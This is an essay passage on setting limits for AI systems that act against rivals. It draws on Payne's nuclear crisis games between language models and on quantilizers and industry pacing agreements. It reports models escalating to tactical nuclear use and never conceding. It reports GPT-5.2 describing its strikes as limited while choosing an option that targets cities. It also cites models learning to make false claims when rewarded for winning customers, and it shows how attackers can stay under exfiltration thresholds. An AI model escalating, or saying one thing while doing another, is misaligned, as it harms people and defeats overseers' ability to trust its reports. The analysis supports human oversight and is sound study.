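| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

In 95% of the games, at least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the smallest being a symbolic gesture, and no model chose any of them in any game.

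GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. In open-ended games it held back, and its rivals learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, its median peak on Payne's escalation scale of 1,000 rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900, and it won most of its games. When it played itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. Restraint was stable when both sides showed it but led to defeat when only one did, which is roughly what Carlsmith fears and what Clausewitz would have expected.

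Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the rules explain much of it. A player who chose a lower rung than its opponent lost ground, and the scoring neither rewarded peace nor deducted points for dead civilians. The scenarios also discouraged concessions. In one, players were warned that appearing weak would make allies defect, and in another that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Payne didn't spell out an objective in the code, but a model that inferred it should win was interpreting the situation correctly. El and Zou's models responded to their rewards in a similar way, learning to make more false claims when training rewarded winning customers.

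The deadlines also came with their own scenarios, so the games can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. There were only twenty-one games, and all three models now have successors. The experiment is decent evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another, but much weaker evidence of how often a model would start a nuclear war if given a reason to avoid one.

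### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

The simplest limit is a fixed threshold that doesn't depend on what the rival does. The shop's four hours is an example, and it gives the system a definite point at which to stop. An attacker can't move the threshold but can make it harder to meet, for example by destroying backups as well as the live website, so the managers can't rely on the threshold alone to limit the system's effort.

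An attacker who knows the limit can also stay just below it. Suppose the defender investigates any computer that sends out more than 1 gigabyte of data a day. An attacker who has broken into 20 computers can send 0.9 gigabytes a day from each and take 540 gigabytes in 30 days without setting off an alarm. If the defender instead picks each computer's limit at random every day, between 0.5 and 1.5 gigabytes, the same theft would set off about eight alarms on the first day. The attacker could still safely send 0.5 gigabytes a day from each computer, but would get only 300 gigabytes in 30 days. The drawback of random limits is more false alarms on computers that haven't been broken into.

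*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes the general principle mathematically. In its model, an opponent sees the agent's policy and then chooses how much to lower the payoff of each of the agent's options. The agent can protect itself by randomising, and the opponent does best by lowering the payoffs so that every option is worth the same to the agent.

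A setpoint can also follow the rival up to a ceiling. The shop might tell its system to match whatever the attackers spend, up to $200,000 a year. The system would then spend little against weak attackers and more against serious ones. A ceiling on one side can also end a race for both. If two rivals each aim to be 10 ahead of the other, but one will not go above 150, that one stops at 150 and the other stops at 160.

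The side with the ceiling has lost that race. A rival who discovers a ceiling can go just past it. Claude stopped at the threat of a strategic strike in all its games with Payne, so an opponent who knew this could have gained ground by going one rung higher. A rival can also bluff. If a fake attack costs a criminal $10 and investigating it costs the shop $1,000, he can spend $2,000 on fake attacks to drive the system to its $200,000 ceiling, then attack for real.

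Whether to publish the ceiling depends on the rival. A neighbour who only wants to be safe may relax after learning that the other side will stop at 150, but a thief would learn how much he needs to spend to win.

### Limits on budget, time, targets and actions

A designer can limit what the system may do to succeed, instead of specifying how much success is enough. The laws of war, for example, forbid deliberate attacks on civilians whether an army is winning or losing. An army that obeys them may still lose. The shop's equivalent limits are the budget and the restriction to its own machines. These protect outsiders even if the managers have badly misjudged the attackers.

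Opponents can exploit such limits. Fighters may put their weapons next to a hospital, although the laws of war forbid that too. A criminal may attack the shop from a hospital's computers, knowing that the defender isn't allowed to touch them. The defender can still block the traffic when it reaches the shop and warn the hospital, so the rule weakens its response without making it useless. Dropping the rule would let an automated system tamper with a hospital's network during an attack.

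A budget gives an opponent a reason to keep attacking until the money runs out. If the shop has $50,000 for the year and each response costs $1,000, it can't respond to the fifty-first attack. If it kept a reserve for restoring the backups, attackers could use up the money for investigations but not the money for recovery.

Time limits need the most care, because a deadline can make a system reckless. In Payne's games, the side that was behind at the deadline lost everything, and two games ended on that turn with a decisive nuclear strike. The shop could create the same incentive by accident. Suppose that after 3 hours and 50 minutes the safe repair needs another hour. A shortcut would take ten minutes but has only a 30% chance of working, and if it fails the shop stays offline for ten more hours. If only the four-hour mark counts, the system should take the shortcut, because the safe repair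 is certain to miss it. If every hour offline counts, the system should continue the safe repair, because the shortcut adds about seven hours offline on average. Four hours therefore works better as a target with a growing penalty for lateness than as a pass-or-fail deadline.

A limit on targets also has to cover the system's actions, not just how it describes them. Payne says that GPT-5.2 never explicitly threatened civilians and often called its strikes limited to military targets. Yet it won one game against Claude with an option that the rules describe as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. A company that checked only what its system wrote about its intentions would miss this.

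Finally, a limit needs some room for mistakes. Each turn, Payne's simulation had a 5 to 15% chance of raising a nuclear action one to three rungs above the one the model chose. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, an accident had raised its action from a lower rung. At a 10% risk per turn, a player who spends ten turns within reach of the top rung has a 65% chance of at least one accident. For the same reason, a defender allowed to delete infected files should keep a copy first.

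### Choosing at random from good ordinary actions

A list of forbidden actions works only if the designer thinks of everything that belongs on it. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that needs no such list. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. Her agent, the quantilizer, starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those people take in the same situation, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to those weights.

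Let γ(a) be how often people take action *a*, and c(a) the harm it does, which can't be negative. The quantilizer only ever picks from a fraction *q* of the distribution, so it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as people do. Its expected harm is therefore limited:

expected harm ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × ordinary expected harm

The harm is at most 10 times the ordinary level when *q* is 0.1, and at most 100 times when *q* is 0.01. The designer only needs to know that people rarely take harmful actions, not which actions are harmful.

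Suppose one in 10,000 of the actions a human security team might take in an attack would cause $1 million of damage to somebody else, and the rest would cause none. The human team's expected harm is then $100 per attack. If the AI wrongly ranks the disastrous action as best, a maximiser takes it every time and causes $1 million of damage. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 takes it 1% of the time, for an expected harm of $10,000.

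The same cap also limits the AI's skill, for example when only one in 1,000 ordinary responses would stop a new kind of attack and the AI ranks that response first.

| Fraction *q* | Expected harm per attack, at most | Chance of picking the response that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitating people) | $100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | $1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | $100,000 | 100% |

*explained simply quantilizers* suggests choosing the fraction *q* according to how much risk one will accept. That is sensible against the weather, but an attacker who studies the shop will design attacks that the usual responses don't stop. If the working response becomes ten times rarer, at one in 10,000, the shop has to cut *q* tenfold to keep the same chance of finding it, and the limit on harm rises tenfold. The shop then can't fix *q* in advance, because the value it needs depends on the attacker.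 If the best reply is something no person has ever done, the quantilizer will never find it, whatever *q* is.

An opponent can also provoke the quantilizer repeatedly. If the limit on expected harm is $10,000 per attack, 1,000 attacks raise the total limit to $10 million, compared with $100,000 for the human team. The risk can grow even faster when harm requires a combination of actions. Suppose three commands in a row would wipe the backups, and people give each one 1% of the time, independently, so the whole sequence happens one time in a million. A quantilizer that chooses separately at each step, with *q* at 0.1, may give each command 10% of the time and the whole sequence one time in 1,000. Choosing a complete plan at the start limits the increase to a factor of ten, but the plan must then specify in advance how to respond to whatever the attacker does. MIRI reports Taylor's finding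 that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The ordinary actions also have to be reasonably safe. An attacker who knows that the team always restarts a suspicious server could plant a program that erases the server when it restarts.

MIRI offers the quantilizer as a partial answer to the problem of mild agents that build strong ones. A mild agent may well build a maximiser, because maximising is a good way to reach even a modest goal. A quantilizer will rarely do so if building one is very unusual in the distribution of ordinary actions it draws from. But Mozilla and other defenders now hand much of their search for flaws to powerful AI models, so delegating to a strong model might be quite normal for an agent that imitates security teams.

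Nobody has shown how to build a quantilizer on a large scale, either. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought says that how to train one is an open problem. The commenter prefers AI systems that are risk-averse because each extra unit of resources is worth less to them, which is close to what Pihlakas proposes for money.

A quantilizer seems best suited to routine work inside the shop's own network, where ordinary responses are usually good enough and the budget limits how many it can make. It's a poor choice against a skilled attacker who can keep searching for the response it is least likely to choose.

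### Limits that rivals agree on

So far, each limit is one that a side adopts alone, and the other side may profit from it. If both sides accept a limit, neither loses its place. This is especially true of positional goals, because lowering everyone's result equally doesn't change their ranking. The shop and its competitors could agree to publish every new attack within a day, so that each gives up its head start on the condition that the others do too.

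The difficulty is making sure others keep the agreement. If inspectors visit every three months, and cheating gains a month's lead for every month it goes unnoticed, a cheater can get about three months ahead. That may be tolerable when the competitors are shops, but not when a three-month lead is enough to win permanently.

AI companies are arguing about such an agreement for themselves. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that the essay proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to advance, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

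If the companies ever agree on a limit, the evaluators could show each one whether the others were keeping to it, though evaluators alone don't slow anybody down. Without that assurance, a promise by one company is fragile. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Whether a limit like that applies depends on the competitor's progress as well as the company's own.

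Later that September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and it isn't legally enforceable. A company that is behind may also see an equal slowdown as a way of keeping it behind. Companies or countries outside the agreement can carry on as before.

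Agreed limits work only with rivals who would rather not race. AI companies may be such rivals, since each says it fears what the others might build. The criminals attacking the shop are more like Carlsmith's locusts, because they have nothing to gain from promising to attack less.

### Who decides when the contest is lost

A limit is useful only if something happens when the system reaches it, and the system itself is a bad judge of when it has. In Payne's games, models could describe a danger without acting on it, and could believe they were winning when they were about to lose. In one game, Claude remarked that it might be underestimating the risk of further escalation, and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. In another, Claude had 3.98 of the 5 points it needed, with one turn left after the current one, and took GPT-5.2's caution as a sign of failing resolve. GPT-5.2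 threatened a strategic strike that same turn and won.

The shop should therefore measure the hours and the spending with a separate program that the defender can't alter. When the budget runs out, the defender should stop its investigations, restore what it can from the reserve and call the person on duty. That person can pay for outside help, take the shop offline until the morning, or accept that some data are gone. Attackers often work in the middle of the night, so the managers should choose one of these options beforehand for the defender to use if nobody answers.

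The duty officer needs limits as well. During an attack, another $10,000 always looks small next to what the shop might lose, and approving requests one at a time puts no limit on the total. The managers can decide in advance how much extra the duty officer may authorise and who must approve anything beyond that. Only the managers should be able to change the goal, and breaking into somebody else's computers should be left to the police.

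In a war, the corresponding decision belongs to political leaders, because only they can say what made the war worth fighting. An AI system running part of the fighting might accurately report that it could still win if allowed to hit more targets. Whether winning is worth hitting them is a separate judgement. Payne's models never chose even a symbolic concession, so there is little reason to leave that judgement to them.
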